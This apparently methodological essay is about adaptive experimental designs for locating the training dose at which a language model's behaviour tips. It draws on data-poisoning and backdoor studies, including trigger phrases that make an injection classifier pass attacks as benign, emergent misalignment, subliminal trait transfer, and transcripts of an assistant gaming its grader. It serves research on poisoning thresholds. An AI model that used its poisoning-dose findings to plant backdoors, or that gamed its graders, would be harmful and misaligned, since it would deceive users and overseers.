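# Adaptive Experimental Designs for Finding the Training Dose at Which a Model's Behaviour Changes

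## What a behavioural tipping point is and why finding one is expensive

Language models pick up many of their behaviours from particular parts of their training data. Some of these behaviours have a tipping point, an amount of that data below which the trained model almost never shows the behaviour and above which it usually does. Researchers look for it when they want to know how much bad data a training set can hold before the model goes wrong, or how few examples will teach a skill. The search is expensive because they must train a model in full at least once for every amount they try. Adaptive experimental designs, which come from drug trials, explosives testing and psychophysics (the measurement of the senses), reduce the number of training runs by choosing each new amount based on the results so far.

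In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. (Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, on general text; parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it meets a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the number of combinations of model size and text amount to eight. Testing each combination with all three document counts gave 24 configurations, and training each configuration with three random seeds required 72 models.

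They measured perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is from one word fragment to the next, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger phrase as a visible breakdown. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the behaviour did not appear. The tipping point therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, and after 72 pretraining runs its position is still uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

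Souly and colleagues wanted to know whether a larger model, which reads far more clean text, needs proportionally more marked documents. They were not trying to locate the tipping point. They found that 250 documents work about equally well in the smallest model, where they make up 0.0035% of the training text, and in the largest, where they make up 0.00016%. The effect therefore depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. The same pattern held in shorter experiments that resumed training from saved copies of a model, and in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

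Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public interface. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of marked examples a model needed to learn the behaviour. In one experiment that trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, the switch rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 marked examples for all three dataset sizes. Those counts are 5–9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. A researcher who recorded only shares would have reported tipping points about a hundredfold apart for nearly the same number of examples.

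### Terms

A *run* is one complete training of a model at one dose with one random seed. The *random seed* is the number that fixes a run's chance elements, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. The *dose* is the amount of whatever the researcher varies between runs, which may be a number of examples, a share of the data, or a number of training steps. The *response* is the share of a trained model's test outputs that show the behaviour, except in the gibberish experiments, which use the rise in perplexity instead. Runs at the same dose with different seeds give different responses, and the *response curve* shows the average over seeds at each dose. The researcher chooses a *target level* in advance, say 50%, and the *tipping dose* is the dose at which the response curve crosses that level.

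We define the tipping point as a crossing of a preset level because the first dose at which a behaviour is detectable depends on the number of test questions. With more questions, smaller effects become significant, so the "first" dose falls even though the models have not changed. *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a study of how models learn from examples in their prompts, avoids this problem by fitting an S-shaped curve to each measured ability against the logarithm of the amount of training text, then finding where the curve crosses a preset level. For the open model OLMo-2-7B, one of these abilities crosses its 70% level at 338 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), with a 95% interval from 254 to 480 billion. That interval comes from resampling the test items, so it does not account for how the crossing might change with a different seed.

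The tipping dose also depends on the training recipe. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights, by a factor of 16, the number of marked examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. The tipping dose depends on the test, too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour at a 75% share still matched that of a model trained only on correct advice, and it changed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights' answers shifted steadily as the share grew. A given model and dataset therefore have no single tipping dose, and each change of recipe calls for a new search.

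### Where the cost comes from

Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment is a *grid sweep*, a design whose doses are all fixed before any run starts. Using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, their 72 runs took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations (the calculation is not theirs), and the nine runs at 13 billion parameters account for nearly three quarters of that. Adding one more dose, at the geometric midpoint of 158 documents, would take 24 more runs and a third more compute. It would narrow the uncertainty from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of about 1.6, but only if the three seeds at the new dose gave the same result, and seeds often give different results near a tipping dose.

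Fine-tuning runs are far cheaper, but the budget still limits how many can be done. In the English-to-German experiment, Souly and colleagues ran most doses only once at the largest dataset size because of the cost, and did second runs only for 40, 50 and 60 marked examples. At the smallest size they ran each dose twice, except that doses from 30 to 60 got a third run because the results there varied more. This is already an *adaptive design* in spirit, because the researchers put extra runs where they saw that the results were uncertain. Formal methods add a rule for allocating the runs and some knowledge of how well that rule performs.

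### Two targets that are easy to confuse

The tipping dose is the dose at which the *average* response crosses the target level, which can differ from the dose at which *half of all runs* cross it. Let *Y* be the response of a randomly seeded run at a given dose and *L* the target level. The tipping dose solves E[*Y*] = *L*. The half-of-runs dose solves P(*Y* ≥ *L*) = ½, so it is the dose at which the median response equals *L*.

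If responses scatter symmetrically around their average, the mean and median coincide, so the average reaches the target level at the same dose as half the runs do. When the scatter is lopsided, these two doses can differ. Suppose each run either learns the behaviour and shows it in 95% of outputs, or doesn't and shows it in 5%, and a higher dose only raises the proportion of runs that learn it. With a target level of 50%, the two doses are the same, because the average reaches 50% exactly when half the runs have learned the behaviour. With a target of 20%, the average reaches it when only one run in six has learned the behaviour, while the half-of-runs dose is unchanged. The doses can differ even with a 50% target. If the runs that learn the behaviour show it in 70% of outputs and the others never do, the average reaches 50% only when about 71% of runs have learned it.

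Published plots can show either a tipping dose or a half-of-runs dose. Souly and colleagues' pretraining curves average three seeds, so a crossing read off them is a tipping dose. Their fine-tuning plots highlight the median of five runs, so a crossing read off the median is a half-of-runs dose. The half-of-runs dose is more useful to somebody about to train a single model, who mostly wants to know whether that model will show the behaviour. Somebody who expects many models to be trained with the same recipe, and cares how often the behaviour will appear across all their outputs, has more use for the tipping dose.

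When an experiment records only whether a behaviour appeared, the tipping point can only be defined as the dose at which half of the runs show it. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) trained Ministral 3 8B with zero, one, two or four examples of a physical mechanism and recorded whether the model learned that mechanism. It did so in 2 of 6 observations with no examples, 4 of 5 with one, 4 of 6 with two and 7 of 7 with four. The proportion passes one half between zero and one example, and there is no dose in between to test. The dip at two examples could easily be due to chance with so few observations, which also differ in mechanism as well as in seed.

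### The match with drug trials, and where it fails

An early trial of a cancer drug faces much the same problem. Doctors do not know at what dose too many patients will suffer serious side effects, each patient gives them one observation, and patients differ. Brock, in *Continual Reassessment Method*, describes the aim as finding the dose whose probability of toxicity is closest to a rate fixed in advance. In our case, a training run corresponds to a patient, the training dose to the drug dose, and the seed to whatever makes one patient tolerate more than another. If each seed, like each patient, has its own threshold, then the dose at which half of runs change behaviour is the median of the seeds' thresholds.

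Two families of design dominate this kind of work. Up-and-down designs date from the 1940s and follow a fixed rule. In the simplest version, the dose goes down one step after a positive result and up one step after a negative one. The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in 1990, updates a simple curve after each patient, using all the results so far, and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is nearest the target.

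The comparison with clinical trials breaks down in several places, mostly in favour of the person training models. Clinical trials start at a low dose and raise it carefully because an overdose can harm patients, whereas an overdose in training harms nobody. A training run at ten times the tipping dose wastes some compute at worst, and may waste none if it supplies the upper end of a *bracket*, a pair of doses with the tipping dose between them. If the dose is the number of marked examples in a dataset of fixed size, raising it takes no extra compute, but if the dose is the number of training steps, a tenfold dose takes ten times as much.

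Clinical trials also have a different aim, because they must treat patients decently while learning from them. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010) explains that the method gives the next patient its current estimate of the target dose. This is right for the patient, but it concentrates observations near a single dose and leaves the steepness of the curve poorly measured. A researcher has no such duty to a training run, and can choose doses purely for what they reveal, including doses known to be too high or too low.

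Training experiments also differ from clinical trials in timing. Patients enrol one by one and their side effects can take weeks to appear, so a one-at-a-time design suits a trial well enough. A computing cluster, however, can train twenty models at once, and a design that waits for each result before starting the next run leaves most of the cluster idle. The number of *rounds* (sets of runs started together) may therefore matter more to a researcher than the number of runs.

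As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the continual reassessment method or an up-and-down design to fine-tuning runs. The closest work is probably *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, in which Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest training set from which a small model learns modular addition. They used binary search, testing a size, discarding the half of the range that the result ruled out, and repeating for at most 20 sizes. At each size they trained 15 models, using three learning rates with five seeds each, and counted the size as sufficient if any of them succeeded. Finding a single threshold could therefore take 300 runs, and the paper's results are based on more than 200,000.

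If the 15 runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, a size would pass the any-of-15 rule half the time once about one run in 22 succeeded (again, the paper does not make this calculation). The search therefore settles far below the dose at which half of runs succeed. This suits Ebrahimi and colleagues, who want to know what a model can learn when training goes well, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what a model will typically do. Plain binary search also treats every result as final, so one lucky run early on can send it permanently into the wrong half of the range.

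Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched in a similar way for the largest set of facts that a small model can memorise completely. They doubled or halved the size of the set until the outcome changed, then narrowed the range by binary search. A third related method, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, does use a statistical criterion to choose its runs. It selects training runs one after another to fit scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and data. Fitting these laws can itself cost millions of dollars, the paper notes. On a benchmark of 65 fits, the method often came close to the accuracy of the full set of experiments with about 10% of the training budget. But it is designed to make accurate predictions for large, expensive models, and may not be good at finding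 where a behaviour crosses a level.

### What a yes-or-no reading loses

Another difference from drug trials is that a patient either has the serious side effect or does not, whereas testing a trained model gives a rate. Testing takes little compute compared with training, and 300 test outputs are enough to estimate a rate near 50% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. To use a classical up-and-down rule, the researcher has to discard that rate and keep only whether it cleared the target level. Medical researchers sometimes discard information in the same way. *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes* describes how cancer trials convert the change in tumour size, a continuous measurement, into success or failure at a cut-off of a 30% reduction, which loses statistical power.

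The size of the loss follows from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. No fixed way of simplifying a measurement can increase it, a general property that Oda (2026), in *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry*, works through for physics experiments. Suppose that runs at a given dose have normally distributed responses with mean *m* and a known standard deviation *σ*. A full reading of one run carries information 1/*σ*² about *m*. A yes-or-no reading against the level *L* comes out "yes" with probability Φ(*u*), where *u* = (*m* − *L*)/*σ* and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its information, as a fraction of that in the full reading, is

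φ(*u*)² / [Φ(*u*)(1 − Φ(*u*))]

where φ is the normal density. When the mean sits exactly on the target level, *u* = 0, the numerator is 1/(2π) and the denominator ¼, and the fraction is 2/π, or 64%. Matching the precision of full readings then takes π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many runs, 57% more.

The 64% is the best case, and the formula gives 44% at one standard deviation from the level and 13% at two. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) similarly puts the efficiency at two standard deviations below 15%. Yes-or-no readings are therefore very informative only close to the tipping dose, which nobody knows at the start. Kipnis and Duchi also proved that no scheme that fixes its cut-offs in advance can reach 64% for every possible true value, while a scheme that adjusts its cut-offs once, after a first batch, can reach it when there are many measurements. A training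 researcher adjusts the dose instead of the cut-off, but the two are equivalent where the response curve is close to a straight line of known slope. This is a fairly strong argument for adapting at least once, although the result holds for large samples and a search with a dozen runs is a small one.

How much information a yes-or-no reading loses depends on how runs at the same dose scatter. The loss is small if the normal assumption fails because every run near the tipping dose ends up close to either 0% or 100%, since the verdict then contains almost everything that the rate does. The loss is severe if the scatter is normal and seeds differ with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points. In that case, when the expected response at a dose is 35% and the target level is 50%, a "no" keeps about 1.5% of the information in the full reading. The researcher has measured the rate either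 way, so there is little reason to discard it before knowing which case applies.

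## What measured response curves look like

Most search methods assume that the response rises with the dose, and some also assume an S-shaped curve of roughly known steepness. Some measured curves fit these assumptions well, but others depart from them enough to make a search fail.

### One tipping point measured closely

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) appears to contain the finest-grained published sweep across a tipping dose. Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, to classify user prompts as benign or as "injections", which try to hijack a model with planted instructions. Lelle added a varying number of poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones. Each poisoned example was an injection that opened with a trigger phrase (a citation of a technical standard) and was labelled "benign". The response is the share of 60 test injections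 that the trained model fails to flag when they open with the trigger. Every run lasted 200 training steps and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model.

Lelle started with six runs, one each at 0, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 poisoned examples. The response was 1.7% (one prompt in 60) at 10 examples, no higher than at 0, and 100% at 25. These results fit either a sudden jump somewhere between 10 and 25 examples or a gradual rise. To distinguish the two, Lelle trained 30 more models, three seeds at every count from 15 to 24.

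| Poisoned examples | Mean response (%) | Standard deviation over three seeds (points) | Fitted curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1 | 8.6 | 23 |
| 16 | 30.6 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 17 | 39.4 | 7.9 | 42 |
| 18 | 45.6 | 13.9 | 51 |
| 19 | 56.1 | 5.5 | 60 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 17.1 | 68 |
| 21 | 78.9 | 15.5 | 75 |
| 22 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 80 |
| 23 | 91.7 | 2.4 | 85 |
| 24 | 93.9 | 6.4 | 89 |

The rise is gradual. The last column is a probit curve fitted to the ten means by least squares (the fit is not Lelle's):

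*R*(*d*) = Φ( (ln *d* − ln *d*₅₀) / *w* )

Here *d* is the dose, *d*₅₀ is the tipping dose for a 50% target, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The *transition width*, *w*, is the standard deviation of the bell curve whose running total gives the S-shape, so a smaller width means a sharper change. For Lelle's data, *d*₅₀ is 17.9 examples and *w* is 0.24, so one width corresponds to a factor of about 1.27 in dose. The response rises from 16% to 84% over two widths, from roughly 14 examples to 23.

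The curve fits decently. Its largest error is at 22 examples, where it predicts 80% and Lelle measured 69%. Results at that dose varied so much between seeds that a mean of three could easily be off by 11 points. The measured means are also above the curve at both ends of the table, which hints that the true shape is not quite a probit.

A gradual rise makes the tipping dose easier to find. From a response of 0%, the researcher learns only that the dose is too low, but a response of 31% also indicates how far off it is. If the researcher already knew the width, the mean at 15 examples alone would put the tipping dose at about 17. With a true jump, every result would be 0% or 100%, and the researcher could do no better than keep halving the range.

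Lelle repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, with the same data and settings. The first run at 5 examples gave 58%, at a dose where the smaller model had shown no effect. Two more seeds at that dose gave 15% and 3%, so the mean was 26%. The other means were 6% at 3 examples, 66% at 7, 85% at 10 and 96% at 15. The same kind of fit gives a tipping dose of 6.2 examples and a width of 0.41, a factor of 1.5 (again, these are not Lelle's calculations). The larger model, with nearly five times the parameters, therefore needed about a third as many poisoned examples. Its rise was also proportionally broader, though five doses give only a rough estimate of the width.

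Halving the rank of the adapter, which limits how complex a change the extra weights can make, also lowered the mean response at 25 examples from 100% to 53%. Changing the trigger phrase instead lowered it to 79%. A tipping dose from a similar experiment is a useful starting guess, but these results suggest allowing for an error of at least a factor of three in either direction.

### Flat floors, low ceilings and curves without a tipping point

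Lelle's behaviour is among the simplest, since the model has one phrase to learn and the response can range from 0% to 100%. Broader behaviours give less convenient curves. One such behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned only on wrong advice about car maintenance may suggest robbing a bank when a user asks how to make money.

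Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000-example mixtures of correct and incorrect data, then tested each resulting model with 44 questions chosen to bring out misaligned answers. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were incorrect. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. The base model, dataset size and test were the same, so the threefold difference in threshold comes from the kind of incorrect data.

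Those two figures are onsets, the lowest tested shares at which any misalignment appeared, so a larger test might have found lower ones. On a test of 44 questions answered once each, a model that misbehaves in 5% of its answers would give no misaligned answers about one time in ten.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with more mixtures. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with five shares of incorrect data and three seeds for each combination. They tested for misalignment with questions unrelated to the training topic. For the models trained on code, they also reported how often the code itself was poor or dangerous.

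| Incorrect share of the data | Misaligned answers, finance data with obvious errors | Misaligned answers, finance data with subtle errors | Misaligned answers, code data | Poor or dangerous code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 29% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 0% | 49% |

The finance columns stay at zero up to a 50% share and then climb, but they never reach 50%. These curves therefore have a tipping dose in the tested range if the target level is 5%, but not if it is 50%. Code quality declines steadily across the whole range, and the same code-trained models never gave a misaligned answer, so neither behaviour changes abruptly in those runs.

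The misalignment results for code differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who did see some misalignment at 75% insecure code. The two teams made their training data separately and may have graded the answers differently, and either could explain the gap. In Ouyang and colleagues' paper, the alignment table for health data repeats the finance table figure for figure, so there is no usable health curve. The paper also describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant in one place and as a tenfold rise in dangerous outputs in another. Its point for 100% correct data is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so the experiment has no fine-tuning run with zero incorrect data.

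A long flat floor makes searching harder because every dose on it gives the same reading. Wang and colleagues found a measurement that changes at a lower dose. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and identified one that is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. This feature became substantially more active with only 5% incorrect data, when the models' answers still showed no misalignment. A researcher whose doses have all landed on the floor might use the feature's activity to judge whether they are getting closer to the tipping point. However, Wang and colleagues chose the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so someone has to find a dose above the tipping point first.

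Sometimes the response curve stays at the floor. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment and found it consistently in only two. For the other ten, a careful search would have used its whole budget looking for a threshold crossing that may not exist.

Floors can also be well above zero. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on datasets with different shares of unsafe images and had a classifier judge 10,000 pictures from each generator. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. After they removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, the floor was still 13.6%, probably because the model can combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

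A curve like this needs two more parameters, a floor *f* and a ceiling *c*:

*R*(*d*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*) Φ( (ln *d* − ln *d*₅₀) / *w* )

Here *d*₅₀ marks the dose halfway between floor and ceiling. For the image generators, the halfway level is about 21.5% if 26.4% is the ceiling, and the curve passes it at a share a little above 1.2%. A target of 50% or 10% would be meaningless because both lie outside the curve's range. The researcher therefore needs to know both ends of the curve before choosing a target level.

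The test prompts affect the shape of the curve as much as the target does. Nine tenths of Friedrich and colleagues' prompts were adversarial, written to draw out unsafe pictures. On the ordinary prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe at every share of unsafe training data, so testing only these prompts would have produced a flat curve.

Other curves rise steadily, with no tipping point. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with varying shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law, *Cε*ᵃ, where *ε* is the corrupted share and *a* is an exponent that varies with model size and training time.

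A search can still find the dose at which such a curve crosses a chosen level, but that dose provides little information about the model. Doubling the target level multiplies the dose by 2^(1/*a*) everywhere on the curve, or by 2 if *a* is 1. In Lelle's sweep, by contrast, moving the target from 40% to 80% multiplies the dose by only 1.3, because most of the change happens within a narrow range of doses. A tipping dose is worth reporting only when a fairly wide range of target levels would give nearly the same dose.

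### When more of the data gives less of the behaviour

All the curves so far rise or stay flat as the dose goes up. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found one that rises and then falls back to zero. They told Qwen3-8B, another open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no words, but earlier work had shown that such data can pass a model's traits to a copy of it. The team fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on 30,000 number lists, mixing these poisoned lists with clean ones that the ordinary model had written for other users. The response is the share of everyday questions, asked in Michael's name, that the copy answers in German.

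The response was 0% with no poisoned lists, averaged 58.7% over three runs when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was 0% again when all of them were poisoned.

A search that tested only the two ends would have missed the behaviour, and the researcher would probably have concluded that the data was harmless. Binary search cannot start, because it needs the response to be above the target level at one end and below it at the other. Up-and-down rules may go the wrong way, because they raise the dose after a low reading, which moves the search further from the behaviour when the dose is already past the peak.

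The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with newly generated lists and one small change to the training settings. The response averaged 36.7% at a 30% share and peaked at 46% at a 35% share. A target level of 50% therefore has two tipping doses in the first set of runs and none in the second. In both sets, the response is zero at the ends and substantial in between, which is what matters for planning a search.

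The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used transcripts of an assistant gaming the grading of a task, each under an instruction that only the grade mattered. They mixed these with ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction. When the special instruction was present, a model trained only on the gaming transcripts gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. A model trained on a mix with 20% gaming transcripts did so 15.7% of the time.

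The proposed explanation is a small regression model. In the poisoned data, two features always occur together: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Training can therefore link the German output to either one. Training tends to make small changes, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task feature is much larger. But the test questions contain the name without the task, so a model that has linked German to number lists answers them in English. Clean examples contain the task without German, so the model can fit both kinds of data only by linking German to the name.

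In Clarke and colleagues' formula, the fraction of the trait that appears on questions with the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* (unrelated to the exponent and ceiling above) express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. With no clean data, *L* stays below *a*/(*a* + *c*) however many poisoned examples there are. At Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, that is about 3%. With no poisoned data the term *c*/*n*ₚ grows without limit and *L* is zero. When the total is fixed, *L* therefore has to peak somewhere in the middle.

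The formula gets the shape right but not the details. If *a* is small enough to ignore, setting the derivative to zero gives *n*ₚ = √*q* · *n*꜀ at the peak (this step is not in the paper). The peak should therefore come at a 50% share when the clean task matches perfectly (*q* = 1). The measured peak at 30% would imply a *q* of about 0.18, which seems low for clean lists in the same format as the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues treat the model as a simplified hypothesis.

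The results do support one of its predictions, that deleting the trigger should remove the effect if the trigger is what separates poisoned from clean examples. Deleting the names from every example reduced the response to 0% in all nine settings tested. This suggests that a researcher should be most suspicious of a rise and fall when the harmful examples share a cue that the clean ones lack.

Clarke and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of poisoned lists that has any effect. Holding the clean lists at 100,000, they got 0% German answers at the end of training with 400 poisoned lists, 18% with 500, 33% with 650, 70% with 1,500 and 72% with 5,000. The share of German answers rises with the number of poisoned lists over the whole tested range and crosses 50% between 650 and 1,500 lists.

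The minimum depends on the batch size, the number of examples processed in each training step. With 500 poisoned lists and batches of 16, 32 or 64, none of the nine runs produced any German. With batches of 128 or 256, four of the six runs did, with peaks between 2% and 30%. The response seems to begin roughly where an average batch contains one poisoned list, which the regression model does not predict.

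The fall at high shares also disappears if there are enough poisoned lists. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, learned the trait from poisoned lists alone. The mean of each run's highest response during training was 0% with 15,000 lists, 26% with 50,000, 52% with 75,000, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. A rough probit fit (not in the paper) puts the tipping dose near 70,000 lists and the width at a factor of about 1.7. The rise and fall therefore depends on how the researcher sets up the dose. When the total is fixed, each added poisoned example replaces a clean one, and clean examples are necessary up to a point.

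A measured curve can also fall because the measurement fails. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows this in an experiment where the dose is the strength of a push on the model's internal activity while it answers, not an amount of training data. As the push grew stronger, the measured rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45%, then dropped because the model produced fewer and fewer coherent answers. At the next strength after the peak, 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Training on extreme doses can damage a model in the same way, so it helps to record the share of coherent answers alongside the response.

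### Whether count or share is the dose

Adding harmful examples to a training set raises the number of distinct harmful examples, usually their share of the data, and the number of times the model sees one. A search varies only one quantity, so the researcher has to choose which of these to call the dose. For hidden triggers, Souly and colleagues found that the number of harmful examples determines the effect. The experiment with image generators gave the opposite result.

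Friedrich and colleagues varied the count and share of unsafe images separately. Models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images gave unsafe output 20.6% of the time when those images made up 1.2% of a dataset of 7.94 million, and 26.2% of the time when they made up 9.6% of a dataset of 1 million. The researchers then kept the share at 1.2% and shrank the dataset from 7.94 million to 1 million images, which cut the number of unsafe images to about 12,000. The rate rose from 20.6% to 21.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 100,000 images it rose to 23.5%, so share alone does not predict the rate for small datasets, perhaps because the model itself gets worse.

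A higher share of unsafe images also means more views of them, because every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million views. The two models with the same 96,000 unsafe images saw them about 310,000 and 2.5 million times, so the number of views, rather than the share, might explain the difference in their unsafe rates. Friedrich and colleagues checked this by training a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, which doubled the views without changing the share. The unsafe rate rose from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share at the usual training length added 1.6 points, and raising it to 9.6% added 7.0. This check used only 4,000 prompts, so the 1.6-point increase is not far above sampling noise, but the 7.0-point increase clearly is.

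In language models too, how much is learned from one kind of text can depend on its share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and counted how many facts the models memorised. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when biographies made up 10–25% of its training text, and its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, which had four times as many biographies to learn, had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

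More exposure did not help below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times longer at a 20% share, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy stayed near zero. They explain that a small model has limited capacity and lowers its overall error most by using that capacity on the text that reduces error most. Below a certain share of biographies, that text is the web text. A larger model has capacity left over for the biographies, so the critical share falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues found that it falls as a power law of model size.

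These results may be compatible with Souly and colleagues'. A trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so adding clean data should not make the model forget what the phrase means, and a single association takes up little capacity. Unsafe pictures, by contrast, compete with safe ones, and biographies compete with web text. If this explanation is right, the number of examples should matter for a response to a rare cue, and their share of the data should matter for a general tendency or a large body of knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and Clarke and colleagues' results do not fit it neatly. They studied a rare cue, yet the same share of poisoned lists produced a high response in a large dataset and none in a small one.

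A small experiment is a better guide than the theory to whether dose should be measured as the number of harmful examples or their share of the dataset. The researcher picks a dose that produces a middling response, then doubles the clean examples and keeps the harmful ones the same. If the response doesn't change, count is the better measure. If it drops, the researcher tests a second dataset that doubles both kinds of example from the original, which restores the original share. A recovery in the response suggests that share is the better measure. If neither count nor share explains the results, the search needs a fixed dataset size or a fixed number of clean examples, and its answer will hold only for that value.

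### Checks before a search

The way to guard against these problems with the least compute is to train at four doses before any search begins: zero, the highest dose of interest, and two in between. The highest dose should come first, because a response there shows that the behaviour can be produced and roughly where the ceiling lies. The zero dose still needs a training run on clean data, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even when nothing in the data is harmful.

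If the response rises in order across the four doses, the two doses on either side of the target level form a bracket, and no run is wasted. If both ends are low and a middle dose is high, the curve crosses the target level twice, and the researcher has to search each side separately. Two middle doses are better than one because the peak may be off-centre. When Clarke and colleagues trained models for one pass through a million number lists, the German answers were most common at poisoned shares between about 2% and 50%, so a single test at 75% could have missed most of the effect. If all four responses are low, it makes sense to widen the range or use a more sensitive test, because a finer search inside the same range would probably find nothing.

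The researcher also has to record what stays fixed as the dose changes. Lelle added poisoned examples to an unchanged clean set and kept the number of training steps at 200. At the tipping dose, only about 3% of the data was poisoned, so the dilution of the clean examples hardly matters. Wang et al. and Ouyang et al. kept the total at 6,000 examples, so each incorrect example replaced a correct one. The 25% onset for health advice is therefore the combined effect of 1,500 incorrect examples and 4,500 correct ones. It does not show what the 1,500 would do alone or among 100,000 correct examples.

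Experiments also need to control for training length. If the number of passes through the data is fixed, a larger dataset means more training steps, so the dose changes the amount of training as well as its content. Clarke and colleagues had this problem when they added clean lists to the poisoned ones. As a control, they trained one set of models on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as their largest mixture took, and those models still gave no German answers.

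## How much random seeds differ and how many runs to repeat

Near a tipping dose, the response from a single run can be far from the average. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on 25 poisoned examples, one seed gave a response of about 30% and another about 90%. The average over three seeds was 71%, so the dose was above the tipping dose for a target level of 50%. A researcher who had run only the seed that gave 30% would have concluded that the dose was below it.

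### What a seed changes

In pretraining, the seed usually sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. Fine-tuning begins from a finished model, so every run has the same starting weights except those of a new adapter, which are random. Some experiments also use the seed to pick training examples. Lelle's seed sets the adapter's starting weights, the data order and the choice of prompts to poison. Lelle attributes much of the disagreement between runs to the choice of prompts, which is plausible, but all three changed together, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one.

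A seed can also change less than the researcher intends. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports the spread over three seeds. All three runs used the same data order because the training code never passed the seed to the data shuffler, so the paper treats this spread as a lower bound.

Varying both the starting weights and the data order may not produce much more spread than varying only one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a small language model had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found the two sources about equally important for behaviour on unfamiliar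 inputs. In the most extreme cases, changing either one moved accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

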